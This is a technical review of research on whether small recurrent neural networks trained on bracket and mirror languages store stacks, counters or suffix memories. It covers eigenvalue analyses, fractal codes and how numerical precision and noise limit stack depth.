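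Bodén and Blair took 20 oscillating and 20 spiralling networks that had learned a^n b^n and trained them on the one-bracket Dyck language. A network passed if it correctly predicted the start of the next string on 20 random test strings. With the best settings, 6 oscillating and 5 spiralling networks passed, and all of them kept the type of solution they had started with. On 100 new strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78 correct, with a best score of 100, and ten spiralling networks averaged 52, with a best score of 91.

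Bodén and Blair acknowledge that the results conflict with the expectation that spiralling networks would have an advantage. These networks process a's and b's in the same region of state space, so `aa` and `aaaabb` lead to nearly the same state, and the state doesn't have to move between regions. In the oscillating networks, `aaa` and `aaaaabb` leave the same stack but different states, so a test of whether the network treats two such strings alike has to compare its outputs.

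None of the 300 networks trained on one-bracket Dyck from small random weights succeeded. The successful networks got their mechanism from the simpler language a^n b^n, and even their Dyck training strings mostly resembled it. A failure to find stack-like dynamics in a network trained directly on nested strings may therefore be due to the training rather than a limit of the architecture.

### Why training finds the mechanism and loses it

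Bodén, Wiles and colleagues (1999), in *Learning to predict a context-free language*, studied why these solutions are so fragile. About 200 of their simple recurrent networks learned a^n b^n up to n = 12, and all of them oscillated. Their weights fell into eight clusters, all versions of one solution that differ only by swapping the two hidden units or mirroring their values. None of the networks spiralled. Bodén and Blair explain that the two letters can't rotate the state in opposite directions because they share recurrent weights.

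A unit whose slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 0 settles down, while one with a slope below −1 alternates forever between two values. This change in behaviour is called a bifurcation. To fit many distinguishable swings into a bounded range, the unit for a's must have a slope close to −1 on one side, and the unit for b's must have one close to −1 on the other. A small weight update can then carry a unit across. Bodén and colleagues also found that the error gradient is steep and irregular near this border, so gradient descent takes large, erratic steps where it needs small ones. This fits Wiles and Elman's experience of losing their solutions between two and three million letters.

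Slightly changing the weight from the first hidden unit to the second made the later swings smaller for odd n and larger for even n, or the reverse. A misalignment δ would do the same, because λ_a^n changes sign with each additional a while δ keeps the same sign.

### Matching eigenvalues in other networks

To apply the test to a larger network, the experimenter holds the input at one letter and looks for fixed points. Running the network forward finds only attracting ones. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a method of Sussillo and Barak that also finds repelling ones, by starting from many states and minimising

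q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖².

A minimum counts as a fixed point only if q is practically zero there. The Jacobian at that point then gives the eigenvalues. For a network that stores only a height, the alternatives predict the following:

| Mechanism | Push eigenvalue | Pop eigenvalue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-4 stack with one symbol | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Suffix memory that divides by 9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/81 |
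| Three slots that shift their contents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter that adds and subtracts 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, but with no fixed point |

An attracting fixed point for pushes is weak evidence of a stack unless pops have a matching repelling one. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found attracting fixed points even in untrained copies of the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state repeatedly. In the trained network, every eigenvalue was smaller than 1 in size, but a single step could still stretch some distances. This can happen when a matrix lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue but sends (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. An experimenter therefore needs the singular values as well to tell whether a push shrinks all distances.

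Trained networks can learn additive counters. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a ten-unit LSTM on a^n b^n up to n = 100, and it counted correctly to n = 256. Its memory cell rises by a roughly constant amount for each a and falls for each b. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) notes that the increment and decrement must be equal and opposite. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in a single-unit linear network, and found that standard training generally doesn't meet them.

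We can express both kinds of mismatch as the fraction of a count lost per level. Weiss and colleagues illustrate their LSTM's error with a cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98, which loses 0.01 of a count per level. An oscillating network with a product of 0.96 loses |log 0.96| / log 1.42, or about 0.12 of a count per level.

### Stack or counter?

Bodén and Blair call both of their solution types novel stack implementations. Wiles and Elman were more cautious. They remarked that a^n b^n requires only a counter, and the 1995 report calls the mechanism neither a stack nor a counter. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (2001) describes its networks' solutions as counting. The same ambiguity arises with transformers. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) reports that simple probes could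 read the depth of one-bracket Dyck strings from a transformer's internal states. Despite its title, it interprets the result as evidence of counter variables.

A one-symbol stack is equivalent to a counter, so what we call it matters less than whether the network follows the same rule at every stack height. Bodén and Blair make a reasonable case that their networks do, because two eigenvalues and an alignment condition explain how networks trained up to n = 10 could reach n = 19 on average.

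They also admit that the learned weights are too imprecise to produce a true fractal or to generalise to unlimited depth. The limit on depth matters more here, because a one-symbol stack has no nested gaps to lose. In these networks, each pop undoes its push only to within about 4% per level, so the count drifts and causes wrong answers at around twice the training depth.

Later researchers have criticised such counting. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) concludes that none of the early architectures generalised to longer strings with high accuracy. Weiss and colleagues argue that units with bounded values can't count without limit at finite precision and are unstable in practice. They trained a GRU, a gated network with bounded values, up to n = 100, but it accepted one b too many from n = 39 onwards. They say that a GRU could count up by repeatedly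 dividing a unit's value but couldn't reverse the division. Wiles and Elman's networks do reverse it, by transferring the count to a second unit with a steeper slope.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, claim that second-order networks lack the mechanism that counting requires. That claim is too general, since Bodén and Blair's networks were second-order and did count. The experiments don't conflict, though, because Dave and colleagues tested strings of 41 to 500 letters, and Bodén and Blair's best network got no further than n = 29, or 58 letters. Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, aptly call a similar network a "limited counter" and note that it loses information as its state approaches an attractor.

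None of this explains how a network could store the order of symbols. Weiss and colleagues prove that their counter machines can't recognise palindromes, however many counters they have. Wiles and Elman named palindromes as a language that would more clearly need a stack.

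## Networks that must remember which symbols were pushed

When a string can push two kinds of symbol in any order, a stack of depth d has 2^d possible contents. A network that only counts each kind can distinguish just d + 1 cases, because there are d + 1 ways to divide d symbols between two kinds. At depth 12, it has 13 distinct pairs of counts for 4,096 possible stacks. A network that returns the symbols of deep, varied stacks in the right order must therefore be doing more than counting each kind.

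The experiments closest to this test date from 1997 to 2012 and used small simple recurrent networks. Some required much less memory of symbol order than others.

### Two symbols in a fixed order

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained networks with five hidden units to predict the next letter in strings of the form a^n b^m B^m A^n. The 68 training strings had at most 12 letters in each half.

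Before running any simulations, they worked out by hand how a network could do this. One unit counts the a's by moving halfway towards 1 each time, so aaa takes it through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. At the first b, the network copies 0.875 into a storage unit, which holds it while other units count the b's up and the B's down. As the network reads the A's, it counts the stored value down through 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.

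About half of the trained networks learned to predict the changes from one letter to the next, but none got all 68 strings right. The best one failed on 28 of them, all with one, two or four a's. But it handled many strings longer than any in training, up to the 36 letters of a^9 b^9 B^9 A^9. No training string had more than 24 letters, and none with nine a's had more than three b's. A network that had memorised its training strings would instead do well on those and fail on others.

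This network counted b's and B's as one-symbol networks do, with an attracting point for b and a saddle point for B whose main eigenvalues were roughly inverses of each other. It stored the number of a's by displacement: the last a left the state slightly displaced, which affected where the state ended up after the b's and B's. Unlike in the hand-built design, no unit held a copy of the number. When Rodriguez and Wiles plotted the states after the last B, the points grouped by the number of a's for every m from 1 to 10.

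Those groups are good evidence against a suffix memory. With m = 10, twenty letters separate the last a from the point of measurement. If each letter halved the distances between states, the groups would be about a million times closer together by then. The groups for two and four a's lie on the wrong side of an output line, which is why the network misses the change from B to A in those strings. But it still predicts the end of the string after the right number of A's, so its state still encodes the count.

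They also compared strings that leave the same stack, such as a^5 AA and a^5 b^m B^m AA. For m from 2 to 10, the states differed by a total of only 0.070 to 0.079 across the five units. I would give this result less weight on its own, because a network that remembers only the most recent symbols can also reach similar states when two strings share their last two letters.

The experiment can't rule out separate counters for the two symbols, since two counts are enough for this restricted mirror language, which has only 12 possible stacks of depth 12. Rodriguez and Wiles say that their solution "is not a stack" and describe it as a set of counters that depend on one another. Rodriguez's 2001 paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found the same kind of mechanism in a wider range of languages. One of its networks stored a count much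 as an explicit storage unit would, while others stored it in small displacements of the state. Schmidhuber and Gers (2002) replied in *Learning Nonregular Languages* by comparing how well simple recurrent networks and LSTMs perform on such languages, rather than how they store the symbols.

### Recalling symbols that the input doesn't name

In a harder task, the symbols can come in any order. Grüning (2005), in *Dynamic representations of stack- and queue-like syntactic structures*, trained simple recurrent networks on two languages of this kind, one with nested dependencies, which need a stack, and one with crossed dependencies, which need a queue. The networks' solutions resembled simple dynamical systems, which offer an explanation of why the queue language was harder to learn.

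The equations from Grüning's 2006 follow-up paper show the difference. *Processing of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Kirov and Frank, 2012) restates them for strings of 0s and 1s. The stack is a binary fraction x, and pushing a symbol s changes x to (x + s)/2. To recall a symbol, the network outputs 1 if 2x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, then replaces x with the fractional part of 2x. Pushing 1, 1 and 0 takes x from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Recall then outputs 0, 1 and 1 as x returns to 0 through 0.75 and 0.5.

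Grüning's queue recalls symbols by the same rule but, like Moore's, needs a second variable to mark where the next symbol goes. That extra variable plausibly explains the difference in difficulty. Kirov and Frank also found that queue networks took longer to train than stack networks. But they cite an experiment by Christiansen and Chater in which networks of the same size made fewer errors on crossed dependencies than on nested ones. The order of difficulty may therefore depend on the details of the task.

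Grüning's 2006 analysis covered networks with only five hidden units and used the principal components of their states (the directions in which the states vary most). Kirov and Frank wanted a method that would work for larger networks. They trained networks with 20 hidden units on random strings of 1 to 9 symbols, with short strings more common. After each string, the network received a cue for each symbol it had to recall, either F for the next symbol from the front or B for the next from the back.

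The B cue makes this a stricter test than bracket matching, where the closing bracket identifies the symbol to pop. B is the same whether the top symbol is 0 or 1, so the network must read its stack to answer correctly, and a single map must handle both kinds of pop.

Kirov and Frank deliberately stopped training once a network recalled 80% of test strings without a mistake, so that they could study the remaining errors. With their mix of lengths, a network that stored only the number of 0s and 1s in a string could get at most about 51% of strings right, so reaching 80% rules out separate counters. A network could still reach 80% by memorising the 126 strings of up to six symbols, which would score about 85% even if it failed on all longer ones. That is a small number to memorise, given that each round of training used 500 examples. Performance broke down on strings longer than seven symbols,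 although training included strings of nine, so the experiment gives no sign of a rule that works beyond the training depth.

### Comparing the states with a binary fraction

To find out how the networks stored the strings, Kirov and Frank measured how similar the hidden states were at every pair of time steps while a network read a string. They put the averages over all strings in a grid and made a second grid from the distances that Grüning's equations predict. The two grids had a correlation of 0.94 for a stack network and 0.99 for a queue network.

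The figure for the stack is weaker evidence than it appears. Because each push puts the new symbol in the leading digit, the equations predict nearly the same similarity between any two different time steps. Each state is also perfectly similar to itself, so every cell on the diagonal is 1. If the comparison included the diagonal, a grid with 1s there and one constant value everywhere else would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the predicted grid, even though it contains no information about how the network stores symbols.

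Even a perfect match wouldn't distinguish a stack from a suffix memory, because the two are identical until the first recall cue. The queue result is more informative. A queue code stores each new symbol in a smaller digit than the one before, so the state moves less and less as the string gets longer, whereas in a suffix memory the newest symbol always has the largest effect. The queue network's states followed the queue pattern and matched a code that stores the string differently much less well (correlation 0.42).

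Grüning's equations also describe a code without gaps. They use the ordinary binary digits that Siegelmann and Sontag avoided, so the limiting set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which has a fractal dimension of 1. Kirov and Frank call the structure fractal because its branches divide repeatedly, although it lacks the holes of a Cantor set. A network that matched these equations exactly would store a stack, but without the fixed gap that an analog stack needs.

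### Using up digits and letting them fade

Both a digit-shift code and a fading memory shrink each symbol's contribution to the state as new symbols arrive. During recall, a digit-shift code removes the top symbol and moves every symbol below it up, which makes their contributions larger, whereas in a fading memory the old symbols' contributions keep shrinking because the recall cues are just more input. *On the induction of temporal structure by recurrent neural networks* gives this kind of decay as the reason simple recurrent networks cannot represent more than three levels of nesting.

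A network could also leave the stored string unchanged and move a pointer along it. Kirov and Frank tested whether recall depletes the string or only moves a pointer. They took strings that begin with 111 and end in any three symbols, and compared the network's states at the fourth B cue. By then, the network has recalled the three varying symbols and has only 111 left to recall. The states should therefore be the same if recall depletes the stored string, but should still differ if it only moves a pointer.

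The average correlation between states rose from 0.55 at the first cue to 0.84 at the fourth. For queue networks, tested on strings that end in 111, it rose from 0.62 to 0.83. Kirov and Frank conclude that the networks use up the stored string.

The result is evidence against a pointer, but a fading memory would also bring the states closer together, since all the strings receive the same cues. The table shows what each mechanism predicts for Grüning's binary fraction. The suffix memory in the last row halves all differences at every input.

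| | Distance between 111000 and 111111 (same symbols left) | Distance between 111000 and 000000 (different symbols left) |
|---|---|---|
| Before recall | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| After three cues: depletion | 0 | 0.875 |
| After three cues: pointer | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| After three cues: fading | 0.109 | 0.014 |

Kirov and Frank measured only the kind of distance in the middle column, which shrinks under both depletion and fading. The distance in the last column distinguishes the two, because depletion makes it eight times larger and fading makes it eight times smaller. Anyone repeating the experiment should measure both distances.

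The networks' answers provide some of the missing evidence. Strings of up to three symbols made up only about 56% of the test, so a network that scored 80% must have recalled many longer strings in full, including the symbols at the bottom. A network with a fading memory could do this only if its output units detected smaller and smaller differences as recall continued. That is possible for four or five symbols, but depletion is the simpler explanation.

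In stack networks, errors were most common for the earliest symbols in the string. Those symbols are buried deepest and are also held longest before recall, so this pattern is consistent with both mechanisms.

### One string stored twice

Kirov and Frank also trained networks to recall strings in either direction, depending on the cue. After training, they tested whether these networks could recall a whole string in one direction and then again in the other, which training had never required. The networks made more errors the second time but usually did better than chance, which they could not have done if the first recall had used up their only copy of the string.

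One explanation is that the mixed networks stored a stack and a queue side by side. The similarity grid predicted from two separate stores correlated at 0.98 with the measured grid, compared with 0.70 for the grid predicted from a single string with two pointers. The mixed networks also passed the depletion test, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 at the fourth cue.

The high correlations are compatible with backward recall using up the stack but leaving a second copy of the symbols intact in the queue. An intact queue would still contain the three varying symbols, which should keep the states apart. But in a test string that begins with 111, those symbols occupy the fourth to sixth digits of the queue, where they can change its value by less than 1/8, so the states could still be highly correlated.

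The second recall shows that fading and depletion can occur together. Kirov and Frank fitted a statistical model to the errors in the first recall, using factors such as a symbol's position and the number of steps since the network read it. For longer strings, the model also predicted errors in the second recall fairly well. So the first recall apparently left the other copy in place, and the extra errors came from the additional time steps.

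### A mirror language with three levels

Tabor, Cho and Szkudlarek (2012), in *Fractal Unfolding*, used a full mirror language with two pairs of matching symbols. Each 1 needs a matching 2, each 4 needs a matching 3, and a 5 ends the sentence, as in 14325. They first hand-built a machine that processes the language at any depth. Its state is a point in the plane, starting at (1, 1).

| Symbol read | State | Stack, top first |
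|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.25) | 4 1 |
| 3 | (−1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | empty |
| 5 | (1, 1) | empty, ready for a new sentence |

Each push halves the distances between states, and each pop doubles them. The stack containing only a 1 appears at (1.5, 0.5) before popping begins and at (−1.5, −0.5) afterwards. The minus signs mean that the sentence can't open any more pairs. A test that compares states with the same stack would have to treat these two separately, because they allow different continuations.

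Like Grüning's binary fraction, this code has no fixed gap between the values for different top symbols. While the machine is pushing, the first coordinate is above 1 if the top symbol is a 1 and below 1 if it is a 4, but in both cases it approaches 1 as the stack gets deeper.

Tabor and colleagues then trained 71 simple recurrent networks with ten hidden units each. Training began with one level of nesting, then added a second and a third. None of the networks predicted the three-level sentences correctly at first, but some learned them by the end of training. On the eight possible three-level sentences, the best four networks made 1, 3, 3 and 3 errors.

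A network with only a separate counter for each of the two symbols would make at least four errors on the eight sentences, but one that also remembered the last input could make as few as two. It can identify the first symbol to pop, and it fails only when one symbol of each kind remains. Three of the four best networks made at least two errors, so their scores alone don't show that they stored the order in which the symbols were pushed.

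The hidden states provide better evidence. The sentences lead to 22 situations, each a combination of a stack and a stage of the sentence. Tabor and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate the states for one situation from those for each of the others. On average, this worked for 17.6 of the 22 situations, and in six networks it worked for every situation with more than one recorded state. The test is demanding only when each situation has many recorded states, because in ten dimensions a flat boundary can divide any 11 points into any two groups unless the points are specially aligned.

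They also tested whether the states branch like those of the hand-built machine. For each of the 20 situations with a non-empty stack, they found the nearest group of states with one fewer symbol on the stack and checked whether the machine had the same neighbour. On average, the networks differed from the machine in 3.5 of the 20 cases, while random choices would differ in about 15. The best network, trained without noise, differed in one.

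A suffix memory could also pass much of this test. In 14 of the 20 situations, the network has read only opening symbols since the last sentence ended, so the top of the stack is also the most recent input. Only the other six can distinguish a stack from a suffix memory, and an average of 3.5 misses could include more than half of them. An untrained network would be a useful control, since its states already group by recent input.

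The experiment also cannot rule out that the networks memorised the sentences. There are only 14 sentences with up to three levels, the longest has seven symbols, and each network received 5,600 sentences in training. A memory of the last seven inputs would be enough to process all 14.

### How a fractal code can develop gradually

The adjustable parameters of Tabor's earlier fractal learning network already describe a fractal grammar, so training only has to tune the maps. Tabor and colleagues describe the states as starting at a single point, spreading into a line of points and then a lattice, and becoming a fractal whose branches overlap at first and later separate. The depth of nesting the network can handle grows at an accelerating rate until, after a finite time, it can effectively handle every depth.

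A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the state starts at 0.5, one push multiplies it by r, and the other multiplies it by r and adds 1 − r. A threshold at 0.5 reads the top symbol. If r is above 0.5, the two branches overlap and the threshold fails on deep enough stacks:

| r | Greatest depth at which the threshold always works |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 5 |
| 0.501 | 8 |
| 0.5001 | 12 |
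| 0.5 | no limit |

Reducing r from 0.6 to 0.51 adds two levels, and reducing it to 0.5 removes the limit. A network that had memorised strings would not be expected to improve this way. But the fractal learning network starts with the right kind of maps, so its success is evidence that training can tune a fractal code, not that an ordinary network will develop one.

Tabor and colleagues looked for a similar progression in their simple recurrent networks. Networks that did better on one and two levels also did better on three, with a correlation of 0.98 across the whole test phase and 0.53 on the first examples. However, the researchers had deliberately given the networks different amounts of noise. Noise would harm performance at every level, so it could produce these correlations even without a fractal. They raise this possibility for a rival model of grammar learning, but it also applies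 to their own networks.

Their follow-up, *Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness*, compares the two kinds of network on mirror recursion and similar languages. It argues that both, unlike symbolic grammars, change continuously as they learn, and it describes a training scheme that seems to make these languages easier to learn. Continuous change alone doesn't identify an analog stack, since the weights of a network that learns a slot code or a suffix memory also change in small steps.

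### Repeating the analysis on newer networks

All the ordinary networks in these experiments were simple recurrent networks with 5 to 20 hidden units. Neither Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM experiments nor the 2025 paper on emergent stack representations repeats the fractal analysis on a modern recurrent network. The evidence that the LSTMs kept many bracket types in order came from their outputs, not the geometry of their states. The 2025 paper tested only whether transformers represent stack depth.

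A repeat would need strings in which symbols come in any order and pushes resume after pops. At depth 10 there are already enough possible stacks to leave most of them out of training and use them to test whether the network has memorised strings. Some strings should also place closed pairs above an old symbol, to distinguish a stack from a suffix memory.

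## Lowering numerical precision and adding noise

A digit-shift code keeps the deepest symbols of a stack in the least significant digits of the state. Rounding off those digits should erase the bottom of the stack and leave the top. If the network instead stores each level in a separate block of units, the same rounding should erase hardly anything. The test needs no retraining, but the experimenter must predict how many levels a given number of digits can hold.

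### Bits per level

Counting the possible stacks earlier gave a lower bound on memory. Read the other way, it limits the depth n of a stack over k symbols in a state with d coordinates of b bits each:

n ≤ bd / log₂ k.

This limit applies to every mechanism, but it seldom rules any out in a trained network. A hundred units with 24 bits each could hold a two-symbol stack 2,400 levels deep.

A digit-shift code has a tighter limit. If each push multiplies distances by r, every symbol needs log₂(1/r) more bits than the one above it, so the depth that fits is about

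n ≈ b / log₂(1/r).

The base-4 code spends two bits on each level, although its symbols carry only one bit of information. The other bit pays for the gaps. Dividing the second formula by the first gives log k / (d log(1/r)), which is the code's fractal dimension divided by its number of coordinates. A measured dimension therefore predicts how much of the available memory the code uses:

| Code | Symbols | Coordinates | Bits per coordinate for each level | Share of the limit |
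|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Base 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.61 |
| Tabor's triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Base 40 | 2 | 1 | 5.32 | 0.19 |

The base-40 code comes from Bates's software library. One version of the library's hand-built network completes each step of the simulated machine in a single layer, which requires wide gaps in the code. Each pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. In double precision the error starts at about 2^(−53), and Bates calculates that nine pops are reliable, enough for balanced strings of eight brackets. The other version uses four layers per step and base 4 in single precision. By the same arithmetic, it should allow twelve reliable pops with fewer than half as many bits of precision.

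### Why a counter can outlast a stack

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent that sets the scale. The table lists the greatest depth at which each format handles every stack exactly, and the greatest height that two kinds of counter can reach.

| Format | Significant bits | Base-4 stack | Halving counter | Counter that adds 1 |
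|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 4 | 133 | 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 24 | 12 | 149 | about 17 million |
| float64 | 53 | 26 | 1,074 | about 9 × 10^15 |

In bfloat16, four round brackets bring the base-4 state to 255/256. A fifth should bring it to 1,023/1,024, but bfloat16 rounds this to 1. Pushing or popping a round bracket leaves 1 unchanged, so no number of closing brackets returns the state to 0. The state also rounds to 1 at the 6th bracket in float16, the 13th in float32 and the 27th in float64. Some stacks can hold one more level. In float16, for example, the state for a stack with { on top begins with a zero bit, which floating point doesn't need to store, and this leaves room for a sixth level.

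The halving counter lasts much longer because each of its values (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) has a single significant bit. Only the exponent changes, so the counter works until its value is too small for the format to represent. Some hardware replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, which removes between 7 and 52 levels, depending on the format. The counter lasts longer in bfloat16 than in float16 because bfloat16 has more exponent bits, whereas the base-4 stack does better in float16.

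This advantage depends on the state shrinking towards exactly zero. In the base-4 code, repeated pushes of { converge on 1/3, and in bfloat16 the fifth push leaves the state unchanged at 85/256. A trained counter that oscillates around a fixed point at 0.5 would run out of digits in the same way. With two symbols, repeated pushes of each symbol converge on a different point, and at most one of these points can be zero.

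A counter that adds and subtracts 1 fails when the next whole number no longer fits in the available precision, so each extra bit doubles the highest count it can reach. Weiss and colleagues rely on this difference to argue that bounded units can't count reliably at finite precision. An LSTM's memory cell also has finitely many values, but its 17 million levels are more than any test will use.

### Rounding the state at every step

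The experimenter can run the trained network in high precision and, after every symbol, round each coordinate of the hidden state to the nearest multiple of 2^(−b), in units where the hidden-state cloud has width 1. The weights and all other arithmetic stay in high precision. Repeating this for different values of b shows how the stack depth at which the network fails changes with precision.

The grid's even spacing matters because shortening only the significand of a floating-point number would make a code that shrinks towards zero look far more robust than the same code shifted by 0.5. Shifting the grid by a random amount in each run also helps, because a trained network's digits will rarely line up exactly with a binary grid as base-4 digits do.

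In an LSTM, the rounding should include the memory cell as well as its output, because rounding only the output would miss a stack or count kept in the cell. Dave and colleagues point out that the cell can keep counting after successive outputs are too similar for the classifier to tell apart. The output depends on the tanh of the cell's value, which rounds to 1 in float32 once that value exceeds about 9. A cell that rises by 1 for each symbol would therefore hold a usable count long after its output had stopped changing.

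For a digit-shift code, we can work out the curve in advance. Rounding adds an error of at most e = 2^(−(b+1)) at each step. Pushes shrink the old errors, so during the pushes the total stays below e/(1 − r). Reading the bottom symbol of a stack of depth n takes n − 1 pops. Each one divides the accumulated error by r and adds a new one, which brings the total to less than

e × (1 + r)/(1 − r) × (1/r)^(n−1).

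The network still reads the symbol correctly if this is below half the gap g between the regions for different top symbols. Solving for n gives a guaranteed depth of about

n = 1 + [b + log₂(g(1 − r)/(1 + r))] / log₂(1/r).

For the base-4 stack, this is about b/2 − 0.4 levels at b bits of precision. The slope of this line is 1/log₂(1/r) levels per bit, where r is the contraction ratio from the fitted push maps. Changing the width of the gap moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Storing copies of the same number in many units has the same kind of effect, because their rounding errors partly cancel. A network that stores coarse digits in one unit and fine digits in another would have a steeper slope.

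A bounded-depth stack stored in separate units should produce a plateau. The next table compares the base-4 stack with two versions of a six-slot stack. In the first version, every slot holds its symbol at full strength. In the second, each push divides the stored signals by 4 as it moves them down, and each pop restores them.

| Bits in the state | Base-4 stack | Six slots, full strength | Six slots, fading signal |
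|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Up to 12 bits, fading slots give the same results as digits, so the curve has to extend past the point where the slots would run out. A trained digit-shift code may also flatten there, because its pushes and pops don't match perfectly. In Bodén and Blair's oscillating counters, the average contraction and expansion correspond to roughly half a bit per level, so the 19 levels they reached on average need only about 10 bits. Lowering their precision from 24 bits to 12 should hardly matter, and after that each bit removed should reduce the depth by about two levels. An experimenter who tried only float32 and float16 might see no change and wrongly conclude that the count isn't stored in digits.

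Rounding can even improve a slot network. An LSTM's forget gate never reaches 1, so a stored signal shrinks slightly at every step. With an input of 7, the gate's value is 0.9991, and a signal that starts at 1 falls to 0.40 after 1,000 steps. Rounding the state to 8 bits at each step returns the signal to 1. Hewitt and colleagues use this effect in their proof, where finite precision lets the gates reach exactly 0 and 1. Coarser rounding doesn't give a digit-shift code more depth, so better performance at fewer bits would be a strong sign that the network uses slots.

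### What a slope can't tell you

Any dense code, which packs many stacks into a few numbers, tends to hold fewer levels as the precision of those numbers falls. The rotation code on a sphere never shrinks distances, but its number of states doubles with each level, so neighbouring states get closer by a factor of about 1.4 per level. Keeping them apart takes half a bit per coordinate for each level, so depth against bits is also a straight line. A network could also have memorised its stacks. With two bracket types there are 8,191 stacks up to depth 12, and Korsky and Berwick's construction for turning a finite automaton into a ReLU network would need 32,764 units to list them. A small network would have to pack the list into fewer units, which would make it sensitive to rounding too.

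Moore describes a more general form of this problem. If strings may be encoded as numbers in any way, a system that does nothing can recognise any language, because the encoding can already contain the answer. He therefore requires the encoding to come from simple maps, one for each symbol, applied as the string arrives. The corresponding precaution here is to compare the measured slope with 1/log₂(1/r), using the r from the push maps. The rotation code fails this comparison because its r is 1, for which the formula predicts no loss of depth.

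A suffix memory also passes this test, because its window shortens by one input for every log₂(1/r) bits removed. Closed pairs distinguish the two, since a digit-shift stack needs no extra precision to keep an old symbol through ten closed pairs, while a suffix memory that divides by 9 at each input would need another 63 bits to keep it through those twenty brackets. The experimenter should therefore measure the curve with and without closed pairs and record which symbols fail first. In a stack, the symbols at the bottom should fail first, however recently the network read them.

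Raising the precision is also worth trying. If a network trained in float32 fails at a certain depth and the same weights handle greater depths in float64, the network is using digits that weren't available during training. Extra digits wouldn't help a network that relies on slots or a memorised list. The test works only if rounding caused the original failure, so a negative result is only weak evidence against digit storage.

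### Why rounding the weights is a different test

Rounding a network's weights, the usual way to compress it, can miss a stack stored in the digits of its state. The base-4 stack uses only the weights and offsets 1/4, 3/4, 1, 3 and 4, which all fit in two significant bits, so rounding them to that precision changes nothing, however deep the stack. The state, however, needs two more bits for every level.

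Rounding a trained network's weights means its pops no longer exactly undo its pushes, and the damage depends on the type of code. The halving counter whose pops multiply by 2.014 instead of 2 stretches distances by 0.7% too much, yet it still works up to a height of 100. A base-4 stack with the same error multiplies by 4.028 instead of 4 and works only to depth 3. After the brackets `{(((`, its state should go from 0.988 to 0.953, 0.813 and 0.250 as the three round brackets close. It goes to 0.981, 0.951 and 0.829 instead, so the network reads `(` where it should read `{`.

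The counter's error is proportional to its state, so it adds up slowly, but in the two-symbol stack each outer pop also magnifies the errors from the inner ones. One more bit of accuracy in the multiplier cuts the error to 0.35%, which raises the counter's limit from 100 to 199 and the stack's from 3 to 4. So a network that counts well may be far from accurate enough to hold two symbols in order. Rounding the weights measures that accuracy but doesn't show whether the stack is stored in the digits of the state. Bates lists as an open question how much the weights of the library's hand-built networks can change before the simulation fails.

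In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Relationship between Symbolic and Non-symbolic Computation*, Tabor (2009) analyzed an extreme form of this sensitivity. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each of two symbols multiplies it by a constant, a₁ or a₂. A symbol may occur only if the result stays between 0 and 1. If both maps stretch the state, every string ends after a few symbols, unless the state starts at 0. If neither does, any sequence is possible. In the interesting cases, one map stretches and the other shrinks, and a₁ can be written as a₂^(−γ). If γ is rational, the system generates a context-free language that no finite automaton can generate. If γ is irrational, then for some starting states no Turing machine can generate the language.

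The grammar is simplest when γ = 1, where each stretch undoes one shrink, and the number of rules grows roughly with the sum of γ's numerator and denominator. Fractions and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close together, so an arbitrarily small change to a weight can move the system from one class to the other. The counter with multipliers 1/2 and 2.014 has an irrational γ of about 1.01, since no whole power of 2.014 is a whole power of 2. This puts it in the class of systems that can in theory exceed a Turing machine, though in practice it matches brackets correctly up to 100 levels.

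Tabor grants that only infinitely precise weights could settle which class a system is in. For a trained network, I would therefore ask how deep a string must be before the mismatch shows, rather than which class the network is in. In his 2015 paper on recovery from perturbations, Tabor similarly suggests treating two systems as close if the difference between them takes a long time to detect. He also warns that gradient descent is likely to do badly where tiny changes in the weights alter the system's structure, though it may still work if the alterations show up only in long strings.

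### Noise at every step

Rounding is a fixed rule, so the same string always produces the same errors. Random noise allows a more general theorem. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces analog networks to the power of finite automata.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The state stays within a bounded region. Noise moves the state at random after every step, with a probability density that doesn't change too abruptly from one point to the next. The network must answer correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, where ρ > 0 is the same for strings of every length. The noise doesn't need a maximum size, and the weights may be arbitrary real numbers.

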